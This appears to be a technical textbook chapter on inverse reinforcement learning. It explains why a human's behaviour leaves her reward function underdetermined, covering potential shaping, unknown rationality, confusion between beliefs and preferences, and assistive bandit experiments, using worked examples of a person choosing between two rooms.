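A Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes reveal how strong her preferences are, but watching her isn't enough to recover the whole reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* and described exactly what her behaviour leaves undetermined.

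Their human maximizes reward plus a bonus for varying her actions, with weight 1/β. This leads to a Boltzmann rule in which she takes account of her own future randomness:

π(a | s) = exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s. Taking logarithms and writing Q as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

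The robot knows everything on the right-hand side of the formula except V, and the human's behaviour contains no information about V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v put in place of V, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has v as its value function. If we put the reward from the formula into the human's planning problem and let g be the difference between that problem's actual value function and v, the planning equation implies that the largest value of g is at most γ times itself and the smallest is at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, g must be zero everywhere.

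Three choices of v for the two rooms show how different the resulting rewards can be:

| v(hall), v(X), v(Y) | Reward for pressing left, right | Reward for being in X, Y | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | She likes pressing left |
| 1.31, 1.11, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.11, 0 | She likes being in X |
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.31, −1.31 | 0, 0 | She likes doing what she usually does |

The last row uses log π as the reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "trivial estimator" that fits observed behaviour perfectly. A robot that used it would learn only her habits.

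Counting unknowns gives the same answer. Suppose a person cooks alone in the kitchen from the first section, which has 27 states and four actions in each. Her reward function has 108 numbers. Her action probabilities add up to 1 in each state, so only 81 of them are independent. This leaves 27 degrees of freedom in her reward function, one for each state.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ambiguity is the same for a Boltzmann-rational human who plans as if she will make no mistakes later. So the robot faces the same ambiguity under either decision rule, as long as it assumes the right one.

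Economists found this problem earlier while studying decisions such as when to retire. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that an observer who wants to infer preferences from choices must first fix the discount rate, the distribution of the person's private shocks, and her present and future preferences for one reference option. Only one set of preferences for the other options then fits the data, but different assumptions lead to other preferences that fit just as well. The observer cannot even tell whether the person plans ahead, because someone who considers only the current step and likes pressing left behaves exactly like someone who plans ahead to reach X.

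The private shocks in these models are passing tastes that the person knows about and the observer doesn't. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a person with shocks of a standard form behaves identically to one who gets a bonus for varying her actions. She presses left on 73 percent of days whether her right presses are slips or reflect passing tastes, but the difference matters to a robot trying to help her. Suppose the robot could make sure that the left button gets pressed every day. If her right presses are slips, her average would rise from 0.73 to 1. If they reflect passing tastes, choosing freely is worth log(e + 1) = 1.31 to her on average, and her average would fall to 1.

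### Potential shaping

The rewards in the table differ from one another in a particular way. *Potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with a potential of 0 for any state that ends the task. Along any path, the additions cancel. A step into a state adds γ times its potential, and the next step, which counts γ times as much, subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and an optimal policy stays optimal. For a Boltzmann-type human, shaping changes the value of every action in a state equally, so the change cancels when the choice rule compares actions.

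Kang also states the converse. If the reward depends only on the state and action, two reward functions lead to the same Boltzmann-type policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, with γΦ(s′) averaged over the possible next states.

There seems to be a contradiction here. The cancellation works whatever the doors do, so shaping should never affect behaviour. But "likes pressing left" and "likes being in X" predict different behaviour after the swap. The explanation lies in events that never happened. Start with a reward of 1 for pressing left, and let X have a potential of −1.11. The shaped reward is then:

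| Event | Shaped reward | Reward if she simply likes X |
|---|---|---|
| Left button leads to X | 0 | 0 |
| Right button leads to Y | 0 | 0 |
| Being in X | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Left button leads to Y | 1 | 0 |
| Right button leads to X | −1 | 0 |

The shaped reward describes a person who likes X but hates getting there with the right-hand button. After the swap she keeps pressing the left one, as the cancellation argument requires. A person who simply likes X differs from her only in the last two rows, which describe events that couldn't happen with the original doors, so the robot has no evidence about either row.

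Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that can depend on the next state. They prove that if a new environment changes the consequences of an action in some state, then for any number, the feasible set contains a reward function that gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. For example, "left leads to Y" could be worth 100 or −100, and either value would be consistent with all the observed behaviour.

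Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action removes the impossible events, but predictions can still go wrong when the transitions change. Rawat and Rust explain that the shaping term under this requirement contains an average over the old transitions, which stays in the learned reward after the change.

### When β is unknown

In the Boltzmann formula, β always multiplies the reward, so a robot that doesn't know β can recover only their product, even after it has accounted for shaping. A person with β = 1 and a reward gap of 1 between the buttons presses left 73 percent of the time, and so does a person with β = 0.25 and a gap of 4. The robot can't distinguish the first person, who is fairly reliable and has a weak preference, from the second, who is careless and has a strong one.

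The scale of her rewards makes no difference if the robot only has to choose a room for her, but it matters when the robot weighs her reward against something else. Suppose the robot can give up 0.5 units of reward to make sure she gets the better option. This raises her chance from 73 to 100 percent, which is worth 0.27 if the gap between the options is 1 and 1.08 if it is 4. The robot should help the careless person, whose gap is 4, and not the reliable one, whose gap is 1, but it can't tell which one it is watching.

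The scale of the rewards can also matter when the robot averages over several candidates. Suppose the robot has not yet seen her use the buttons. It gives a probability of 70 percent to a candidate under which X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0, and 30 percent to one under which X is worth 0 and Y is worth 1. The average favours X, by 0.7 to 0.3. If the designer triples the second candidate's rewards, the average favours Y, by 0.9 to 0.7. An optimal human with the second candidate's preference would behave the same at either scale, so the designer could never learn which scale was right by watching such people.

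If β differs between features of the task, as in the work of Merker and colleagues, the robot can recover only the product of β and the weight for each feature. It then can't determine even the relative importance of two features, such as keeping a cup upright and keeping it away from a laptop.

### Places she never goes

A person who prefers room X to room Y and acts optimally never enters Y. If each room has a window, the robot learns from her behaviour whether she wants the window in X open or shut, but it learns nothing about the window in Y. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in states an optimal person doesn't visit can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make going there attractive.

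If the buttons themselves are worth nothing to her, this constraint means that Y can't be better than X, but Y may be only slightly worse or disastrous. A robot that takes her to Y because she has never objected to it has no evidence that Y is acceptable to her.

In theory, a Boltzmann-rational person solves most of this problem because she eventually tries every action. Her behaviour then leaves only the rewards of situations she can't reach completely unconstrained. In practice, she may take a very long time to try some actions. At β = 20 and a gap of 1, she enters Y about once in 485 million trials.

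The robot's own actions can also be missing from what it has observed. In an assistance game, the reward may depend on what both players do. A robot that has only watched the human work alone has no evidence about how she would value situations in which it acts. Designers usually avoid this problem by assuming that only the result counts. In the kitchen game, a sandwich earns 1 no matter who prepared the bread. That assumption may be true of a hungry person, but someone who enjoys cooking would care who did the work.

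### What extra structure can settle

The simplest remedy is to watch the same person in a different environment, here one where the outcomes of the two buttons are swapped. Let a be how much more she likes pressing left than right, and let b be how much more she likes X than Y, discounted to the moment of pressing. With β = 1, the log-odds that she presses left are a + b before the swap and a − b afterwards. If she presses left 73 percent of the time before the swap and 55 percent afterwards, the log-odds are about 1 and 0.2. Solving the two equations gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, so she prefers both the left button and room X.

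Cao and colleagues show more generally that two environments with different transitions or discount rates are usually enough to recover the reward up to a constant, as long as the environments differ in the right ways. The swapped doors don't quite meet that condition, because she spends one step in the hall and one in a room whichever button she presses. The robot therefore can't learn how much she likes the rooms compared with the hall. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering the reward up to a constant from two or three experts who share it.

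A difference in patience can reveal whether someone likes pressing left or likes X, just as swapping the doors can. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, someone who likes pressing left still does so 73 percent of the time. For someone who likes X, the room's value at the moment of pressing falls to 0.56, so she presses left 64 percent of the time. But a robot will rarely meet two people who want the same things and differ only in patience.

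A deadline is more practical. If the task sometimes ends right after the press, a person who likes X has no reason to prefer either button in those cases, while one who likes pressing left still prefers left. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour up to a known deadline can identify a reward that doesn't change over time, up to a constant. The result requires that the robot know what the final state is worth and that the person's possible actions lead to sufficiently varied amounts of time in the different states.

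These results assume that the robot knows the action probabilities exactly. With real data, two similar environments may be little better than one. If each button in the second environment leads to its usual room 95 percent of the time and to the other room 5 percent of the time, the log-odds become a + 0.9b. The log-odds in the two environments then differ by only 0.1b, so any error in measuring that difference becomes ten times as large in the robot's estimate of b. The robot can sometimes create a more useful environment, for example by locking a door, which a later section covers.

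Other remedies add assumptions instead of observations, such as the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. This rules out "likes pressing left" from the start, so the robot concludes that she likes X without testing that conclusion. Kang examines adversarial IRL, which learns a reward by training a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the robot's. It can recover a state-only reward, but it also needs deterministic transitions, a sufficiently connected environment and training that reaches an exact solution. If any of these conditions isn't met, the shaping ambiguity returns.

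Shehab and colleagues consider rewards that may change at every step, which makes the ambiguity even larger. They assume that changes are rare and look for the reward function with the fewest. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour in it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time. They also try to explain the rewards with as few underlying features as possible. In several grid worlds, these assumptions led to rewards that were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. If a person's preferences really do change often, however, the resulting explanation would be too simple.

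Economists usually assume that the reward of one reference action is known in every state. Kang shows that this action's probability and reward then yield an equation for V with exactly one solution. With V known, the formula from Cao and colleagues gives the remaining rewards.

Sources disagree about how much this assumes. Kang calls it "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because some reward function with the chosen reference values fits any behaviour. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong reference value leads to wrong predictions in new environments even though the model fits perfectly. The two rooms show how both can be true. Each room allows only one action, so that must be the reference action. If the designer sets its reward to zero, being in X is worth nothing by assumption, and the robot has to conclude that she likes pressing left. No data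 with the original doors could reveal the mistake. Rawat and Rust's warning seems more important for a helper, which may well face new doors.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) give a result that makes it easier to find differences in reward that behaviour doesn't reveal. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations, if errors are measured by how much they worsen the fit. When one weight is for pressing left and the other is for being in X, raising one and lowering the other to compensate leaves the fit unchanged. Errors in that direction count as zero, so the guarantee doesn't promise that more data will remove them.

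### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues give a formal test for whether an ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, such as the human's policy. Let g(R) be what the robot needs to compute, such as its own best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g.

By this test, most ambiguity is harmless if the robot only needs an optimal policy for the environment where it watched the human. A robot that presses the button for her in the original building can choose left without knowing why she likes it. Google Maps is probably close to this case. Rawat and Rust report that researchers estimated a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The recommended routes use much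 the same roads as the recorded ones, so it makes little difference whether drivers like an avenue itself or only where it leads.

The two explanations also agree about the effects of some changes. If someone pays the person in the hall 0.5 for each press of the right button and doesn't change the doors, both predict that she will press left 62 percent of the time. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that important classes of such predictions are the same for all feasible rewards.

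True potential shaping of the shared reward, including the rewards for events that haven't happened yet, doesn't change the best joint policy of the human and the robot in any environment. The shaping terms cancel regardless of who chooses the actions.

The harm begins when the robot's choice depends on something the human's behaviour didn't reveal. After the door swap, a robot that has settled on the wrong explanation presses the wrong button. It can also fail in the original building if it does a different job from the human. Suppose her right presses are slips and the robot can open the door to X directly, so that she no longer has to press anything. When she was alone, pressing left and reaching X always happened together, but now she reaches X without pressing left. If she likes X, this help raises her average reward from 0.73 to 1. If she likes pressing left, it lowers it from 0.73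 to 0.

This problem especially affects assistance robots because people rarely want a helper that only repeats what they already do. A robot that only imitated people would avoid the problem, but it couldn't provide most of the help they want.

### Measuring the error by regret

The two rooms show why it is misleading to judge a learned reward function by how close its numbers are to the true ones. Suppose the person in fact likes being in X, with a reward of 1.11, and the robot chooses which button to press for her. The distance in the table is the straight-line distance between the lists of rewards for pressing left, pressing right, being in X and being in Y. Regret is again measured against a robot that knows her preferences, with later rewards discounted.

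| What the robot believes | Distance from the truth | Regret, original doors | Regret, swapped doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is worth 11.11 and Y is worth 10 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressing left is worth 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing is worth anything | 1.1 | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average |

All three beliefs fit an optimal human who always pressed left in the original building. The belief farthest from the truth is the only one that never lowers her reward, because it differs from the truth only by adding 10 to both rooms. With the belief closest to the truth, the robot chooses at random.

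Lazzati and Metelli base their framework on this kind of loss. For a robot that must plan in a new environment, the loss is the difference in true reward between the best policy for that environment and the robot's own policy. They list distance between reward functions as a separate measure, for cases where the goal is to learn the reward itself.

Lazzati and Metelli's framework also refines the yes-or-no test of Skalse and colleagues. Under that test, the ambiguity is harmful if a single feasible reward requires a different policy, even if the robot would lose almost no reward by following the wrong one. Lazzati and Metelli instead calculate how much the robot could lose, which also lets it choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss.

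How much she loses depends on where the robot will work. Suppose the robot believes she likes pressing left. If the doors are swapped on one day in a hundred, she loses an average of 0.01 a day. If the swap is permanent, she loses 1 a day, which is everything she could have gained.

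## When the robot misjudges how its partner chooses

The results on swapped doors and potential shaping assumed that the robot knew how the human turns her preferences into actions. She was either optimal or Boltzmann-rational with only β unknown. No designer knows a real person's decision rule. If the robot has to infer both the human's decision rule and her reward from the same behaviour, the ambiguity gets much worse, and watching her in more environments no longer removes it.

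### One behaviour, opposite preferences

Suppose the person in the hall always goes to room X. When someone swaps the doors, she presses the other button and goes to X again. If the robot knew that she was optimal, it could now conclude that she prefers X. Without a known decision rule, at least three explanations remain:

- She likes X and always chooses the best option.
- She dislikes X and always chooses the worst option.
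- She doesn't care where she goes and has a fixed habit of going to X.

These explanations predict the same presses under every arrangement of the doors. But a robot that can open one room for her should open X if she likes X and Y if she dislikes X. If she is indifferent, it needn't do anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. The robot knows her policy π in every state and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. The proof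 uses the planner that returns π whatever the reward is.

They then build three pairs that fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action she takes, 0 for any other |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action she takes, 0 for any other |
| Follow π regardless of the reward | 0 for everything |

Nobody would accept these as descriptions of a person, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. But a good description can also have its signs reversed. If planner p with reward R describes a person well, then a planner that does the opposite of p, combined with −R, produces exactly the same behaviour. Under the Boltzmann formula, for example, a person who chooses left 73 percent of the time may have β = 1 and value left at 1 more than right, or β = −1 and value left at 1 less than right.

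Bayes' rule can't resolve this. Suppose the robot assigns a 90 percent chance that the person always chooses the best option and a 10 percent chance that she always chooses the worst, and starts with even odds on whether she prefers X or Y. After she goes to X once, the robot's belief that she prefers X is 0.9, which is just the designer's prior belief in her rationality. It stays at 0.9 even after she has gone there a thousand times, because both hypotheses predict that she will keep making the same choice.

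The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two scientific theories that make identical predictions. Their relative probability never changes, but this doesn't matter because both work equally well for prediction. Similarly, a robot that only had to predict the person's next move wouldn't need to know which explanation was right. An assistant would, because it has to choose a room for her, and the best choice depends on the explanation.

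The possible loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. In the hall, if each room is worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A robot that tosses a coin to pick a room limits its expected regret to 1, and it can't guarantee less without assumptions about the planner.

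### Why simplicity does not help

The obvious reply is that a person who always does the opposite of what she wants is a contrived explanation, and the robot should prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument goes like this:

1. Given any pair that fits, a program can produce π by applying the planner to the reward. That takes one short instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π.
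2. Given π, a program can produce each degenerate pair with a few more short instructions, such as "reward 1 if the action matches π".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing both planner and reward takes little more than two minus signs, so a sensible account of a person and its exact opposite are about equally complex.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a program one character long, so the authors assume a "reasonable" language, in which the operations above have short programs.

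Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Penalizing running time doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. Neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a person who follows a habit in some states and greedily maximizes reward in the rest.

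Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but this is a conjecture. A sensible account would have to describe human biases in great detail. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after thinking about irrelevant digits from their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. The conjecture seems plausible, but the robot has a problem even if it is false. If a sensible account and its opposite are equally simple, the robot can't use simplicity to decide which room to open.

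### What each remedy assumes

People often agree when they judge each other's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and a robot also needs some to infer human preferences.

One approach is to give the robot a list of known biases. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used Bayesian inference to estimate preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, which makes immediate rewards disproportionately tempting. Suppose someone sets out for a salad bar five times and each time ends up in the doughnut shop on the way. If she preferred salad by 1 and were Boltzmann-rational with β = 3, the chance of five doughnut visits in a row would be less than one in a million, so a robot that allows only random mistakes concludes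 that she prefers doughnuts. A robot that knows about temptation can also consider that she prefers salad but gives in when doughnuts are close. If she sometimes takes a detour to avoid the shop, that explanation fits much better than a preference for doughnuts. The approach assumes that her biases are on the list, and a missing bias can mislead the robot just as a missing preference can.

The designer can also have the robot observe behaviour in tasks where the person's reward is known. The robot can learn her planner from these tasks and use it to infer her rewards in others. In the hall, someone could offer the person money for going to X. If she goes there, the robot can reject the idea that she always chooses the worst option, but only by assuming that she wants the money. A person who hated money and always chose the worst option would also go to X. The robot must also assume that she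 plans in the same way elsewhere, though someone who is patient in a paid experiment may be impulsive about doughnuts.

A more ambitious idea is to learn the biases from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 2019 conference submission, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, in which a flexible planner starts out as noisily rational and adapts to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. They call it "a promising first try". The data alone can't identify the true planner, because other planners fit equally well. The method therefore assumes that the true planner is close to noisy rationality, so that a robot starting there finds it before the others.

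Another proposal treats biases as good uses of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. This is hard to work out in practice, and it assumes that people want roughly what promotes evolutionary fitness, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann reject.

Most designers would readily assume that people usually move towards what they want, and this is enough to rule out the possibility that a person always chooses the worst option. Cases like the doughnuts are harder, because reasonable observers could disagree about whether a choice is a preference or a lapse. These cases become more serious if the robot can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. If its planner treats every purchase as rational, the system can't distinguish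 satisfying a preference from overriding one.

### Beliefs mistaken for preferences

A person can also choose badly because she is wrong about the world. Suppose she walks home every day by a road that takes 12 minutes. A path through the park takes 5 minutes if its gate is open. If the gate is locked, she has to turn back, and the whole trip takes 20 minutes. The robot knows that the gate is always open.

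If she cares only about time, she should take the path when she thinks the gate is more than 53 percent likely to be open. At 40 percent, she expects the path to take 14 minutes, so she takes the road. But she would also take the road if she knew the gate was open and disliked the path as much as 10 extra minutes of walking. Or she might be 80 percent sure the gate is open, which makes the path's expected time 8 minutes, and dislike the path as much as 5 extra minutes of walking. She might also not know that the path exists.

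A robot that assumes she knows what it knows will conclude that avoiding the path is worth at least 7 minutes to her, and will never suggest it. If she was only mistaken about the gate, the robot could have saved her 7 minutes a day by correcting her. But if avoiding the path is worth 10 minutes to her, she loses the equivalent of 3 minutes each time the robot leads her through the park.

Wrong guesses about beliefs can reverse the inferred preference. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, and Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, having concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens. The two reward functions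 are exact opposites, and Alice is rational in both cases, given what she believes.

An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. That requires knowing what the parts of the procedure represent, which is hard to work out for a human brain. In practice, the observer would watch her play when she knows Bob's hand. This works because the observer then knows her beliefs and assumes that she acts sensibly on them.

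Decision theory has a standard way to separate beliefs from tastes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, restate a classic result by Leonard Savage. Under certain conditions on a person's choices, the value of an option x is

ν(x) = Σ p(s) u(x(s))

where p(s) is her probability for state s of the world and u measures how much she likes the outcome of x in that state. One of the conditions is *state independence*, which means that she likes an outcome equally in every state. Suppose she carries an umbrella. She may think that rain has a probability of 20 percent and that getting wet would cost her 10, or that it has a probability of 40 percent and would cost her 5. The expected cost is 2 either way. Small bets on the weather would reveal her probability, but only if a coin is worth the same to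 her in rain and in sunshine. If its value also depends on the weather, the bets have the same ambiguity as the umbrella.

Rawat and Rust show how much information is missing by counting the unknowns. The lone cook's behaviour provides 81 independent numbers, but her beliefs about what each of four actions leads to in each of 27 states contain 27 × 27 × 4 = 2,916 probabilities, and her rewards are also unknown. Economists usually deal with this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and add that it is implicit in methods that learn rewards from recorded transitions without an explicit model of the world.

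If the reward is known, behaviour can also reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that assumed a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They attributed suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. The assumption about rewards is reasonable for a professional match, but few household tasks have such an obvious score.

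Other researchers infer beliefs and desires together. In the Bayesian theory of mind, from cognitive science, the observer models a person as planning under uncertainty, possibly with false beliefs. This can work when people seek information. If the woman in our example walks up to the gate, looks at it and then takes the path, she probably wanted the path all along but wasn't sure it was open. Another group modelled people for whom attention takes mental effort, and estimated that effort along with the reward. These models replace rational expectations with assumptions about how people form beliefs. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust found relatively little work on whether suboptimal behaviour comes from wrong beliefs or from an inability to optimize.

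### A partner who is still learning what she likes

A person may also be wrong about her own preferences. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, give the example of someone who tries different ways of organizing her desk. If a robot assumes she already knows what she likes, it will mistake her experiments for preferences.

They model this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. There are N arms, and each has an average payoff that the human doesn't know. In every round:

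1. The human suggests an arm, based on the payoffs she has seen so far.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot doesn't see the payoff.

Regret is the difference between the best arm's average payoff and that of the arm the robot pulled, summed over all rounds. The robot can remember every suggestion and pull, but it can learn about the payoffs only from its partner's suggestions.

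If the human already knew the best arm and made only random mistakes, the robot could do well by pulling whichever arm she had suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its total expected regret would stay below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. With two arms whose average payoffs differ by 1, and a human who suggests the better one 73 percent of the time, the limit is about 9.

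The same rule can make an error permanent when the human is learning. Suppose she knows that arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, but she has never tried it. She is greedy, so after trying B she always suggests the arm with the higher average reward so far.

- In round 1 she suggests B, the robot pulls it, and it pays 0. This happens 20 percent of the time.
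- In round 2 her average for B is 0, so she suggests A. Each arm now has one suggestion, and the robot breaks the tie by following the latest one.
- In round 3 she suggests A again, which now leads by two suggestions to one.

From then on, she never sees another payoff from B, so she never changes her mind, and the robot never overrules her. They lose 0.3 per round, about 300 over 1,000 rounds. The robot has counted her 999 suggestions of A as separate pieces of evidence, but they all come from one unlucky pull.

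The robot can avoid this by exploring on the human's behalf. Chan and colleagues consider a robot that pulls every arm infinitely often, but more and more rarely, and otherwise follows the most frequent suggestion. For example, it could reserve rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on for one arm, which takes up only ten of the first 1,000 rounds. If the human suggests the arm with the highest average more often than any other, the regret per round falls to zero in the long run. The robot doesn't need to see any payoffs, but it needs to know that her suggestions are based on a limited sample.

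### A poor learner who is easy to help

The best learners don't always make the best partners. A human who follows *win-stay-lose-shift* suggests the same arm again if it just gave a reward of 1, and a different arm at random if it gave 0. On her own, she never settles on one arm. If one arm gives 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.5, she will spend about 29 percent of her rounds on the worse arm, however long she plays.

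But a robot that knows her rule can work out every payoff. If it pulled arm A and she suggests A again, A paid 1. If she suggests something else, A paid 0. The robot can therefore ignore her suggestion as advice and use it only as a report on the last payoff. With that information, it can run any bandit algorithm it likes, so the pair can do as well as an optimal player who sees the payoffs directly. The human doesn't have to be trying to inform the robot. (Mistaking a person who acts for herself for one who is deliberately teaching is a separate error, which the next section discusses.)

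Chan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much information the human's suggestions must contain. Suppose that each of the N arms is equally likely to be the best one, and that the robot picks a wrong arm with probability at most f. The derivation measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds:

1. Before the human suggests anything, the uncertainty about the best arm is log N bits, with logarithms to base 2.
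2. Imagine someone who sees all her suggestions, and therefore knows which arm the robot would pick. To find the best arm, this observer still has to learn whether the robot is wrong, which takes at most 1 bit.
3. If the robot is wrong, the observer must also learn which of the other N − 1 arms is best. That takes at most log(N − 1) bits and is necessary with probability at most f.
4. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + f · log(N − 1), which is less than 1 + f · log N.
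5. The information in the suggestions is the initial uncertainty minus the remaining uncertainty, so it is at least

   log N − 1 − f · log N = (1 − f) · log N − 1

With 16 options and an error rate of 10 percent, this gives 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 bits. The true minimum is higher, because finding out whether a robot with a 10 percent error rate is wrong takes only 0.47 bits on average, not 1. Using the exact values in steps 2 and 3 gives 3.1 bits.

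No robot can overcome this limit by reasoning better. The human's suggestions also can't contain more information about the best arm than the payoffs she has seen, so the robot must make sure she sees enough payoffs from each arm.

### What the wrong model costs

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm gave a reward of 1 or 0, and its probability of giving 1 was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Always pulling the best arm would earn a total of 40 on average. They trained a neural network to assist each type of simulated human, then also paired each network with the other types.

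The humans included an *ε-greedy* learner, who suggests the arm with the best average so far but picks at random 10 percent of the time. Thompson sampling suggests each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the payoffs so far. The upper-credible-limit rule favours arms that might turn out to be good, and researchers have used it to model how people behave in bandit tasks. The Gittins index is the optimal strategy for a related problem with an infinite number of rounds. The noisily optimal human knows the best arm from the start and makes random mistakes. This table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward:

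| Simulated human | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes she is noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The ε-greedy learner gained 2.13 from a robot that modelled her correctly and lost 3.95 with one trained for a human who already knew the best arm. She would have done better alone than with any robot trained for a different type of human. Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most from correct modelling, which brought its regret to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best player without help. The small loss for the Gittins index is due to imperfect training, since a robot that copied the human's choices would have changed nothing.

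The wrong model also made the robot's beliefs less accurate. In a separate test, the robot watched an ε-greedy learner make five choices, without acting itself, and estimated the payoffs. When it assumed that the learner was noisily optimal, its estimate was worse on average than the uniform prior it started with.

Some wrong models did much less harm than others. The robot trained for the ε-greedy learner also helped the win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling and upper-credible-limit humans, by 0.33 to 1.76. For three of the five learners, a robot trained for a different learner did slightly better than the one with the correct model. The upper-credible-limit human, for example, gained 2.51 from the robot trained for Thompson sampling and 2.43 from the robot trained for her own strategy. A designer who knows only that the human is learning may therefore do better to use a rough model of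 learning than to assume the human already knows what she wants.

The information bound also had some predictive value. Chan and colleagues measured how much information each human's first five choices contained about the best arm, and compared it with the pair's regret. The correlation was −0.82 across a dozen simulated policies, so more informative humans tended to be easier to help. Less random versions of the same strategy also tended to be easier to help.

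In another version, the robot moved first in each round and either pulled an arm itself or let the human choose. If the robot had trained with a human who was still learning, it first tried the arms so that she could see their rewards, then let her choose for a while, and finally pulled the arm she seemed to like best. If it had trained with a noisily optimal human, the robot skipped the exploration because she had nothing to learn.

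The humans in these experiments were all simple programs, so the experiments show that a wrong model can make the robot's help harmful, but not how often this would happen with people. Chan and colleagues describe only one of the five rules, the upper-credible-limit rule, as a model of human behaviour. Simulated humans following that rule were also the only ones who still benefited when the robot assumed they were noisily optimal. This is mildly encouraging, though it is one model in one task.

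### People without a complete ranking

Even the learners in the bandit study have a best arm to discover, but a person may have no complete ranking of her options. In that case, no single θ describes what she wants.

Benavoli and colleagues model such a person with several utility functions. Suppose she cares about how quick and how healthy dinner is. The sandwich beats the soup by 2 on speed, and the soup beats the sandwich by 2 on health. She can't say which is better overall. If someone makes her choose, the weight she gives each consideration varies from one occasion to the next. Let the weight on speed average 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She then picks the sandwich whenever that weight is above 0.5, which is about 69 percent of the time.

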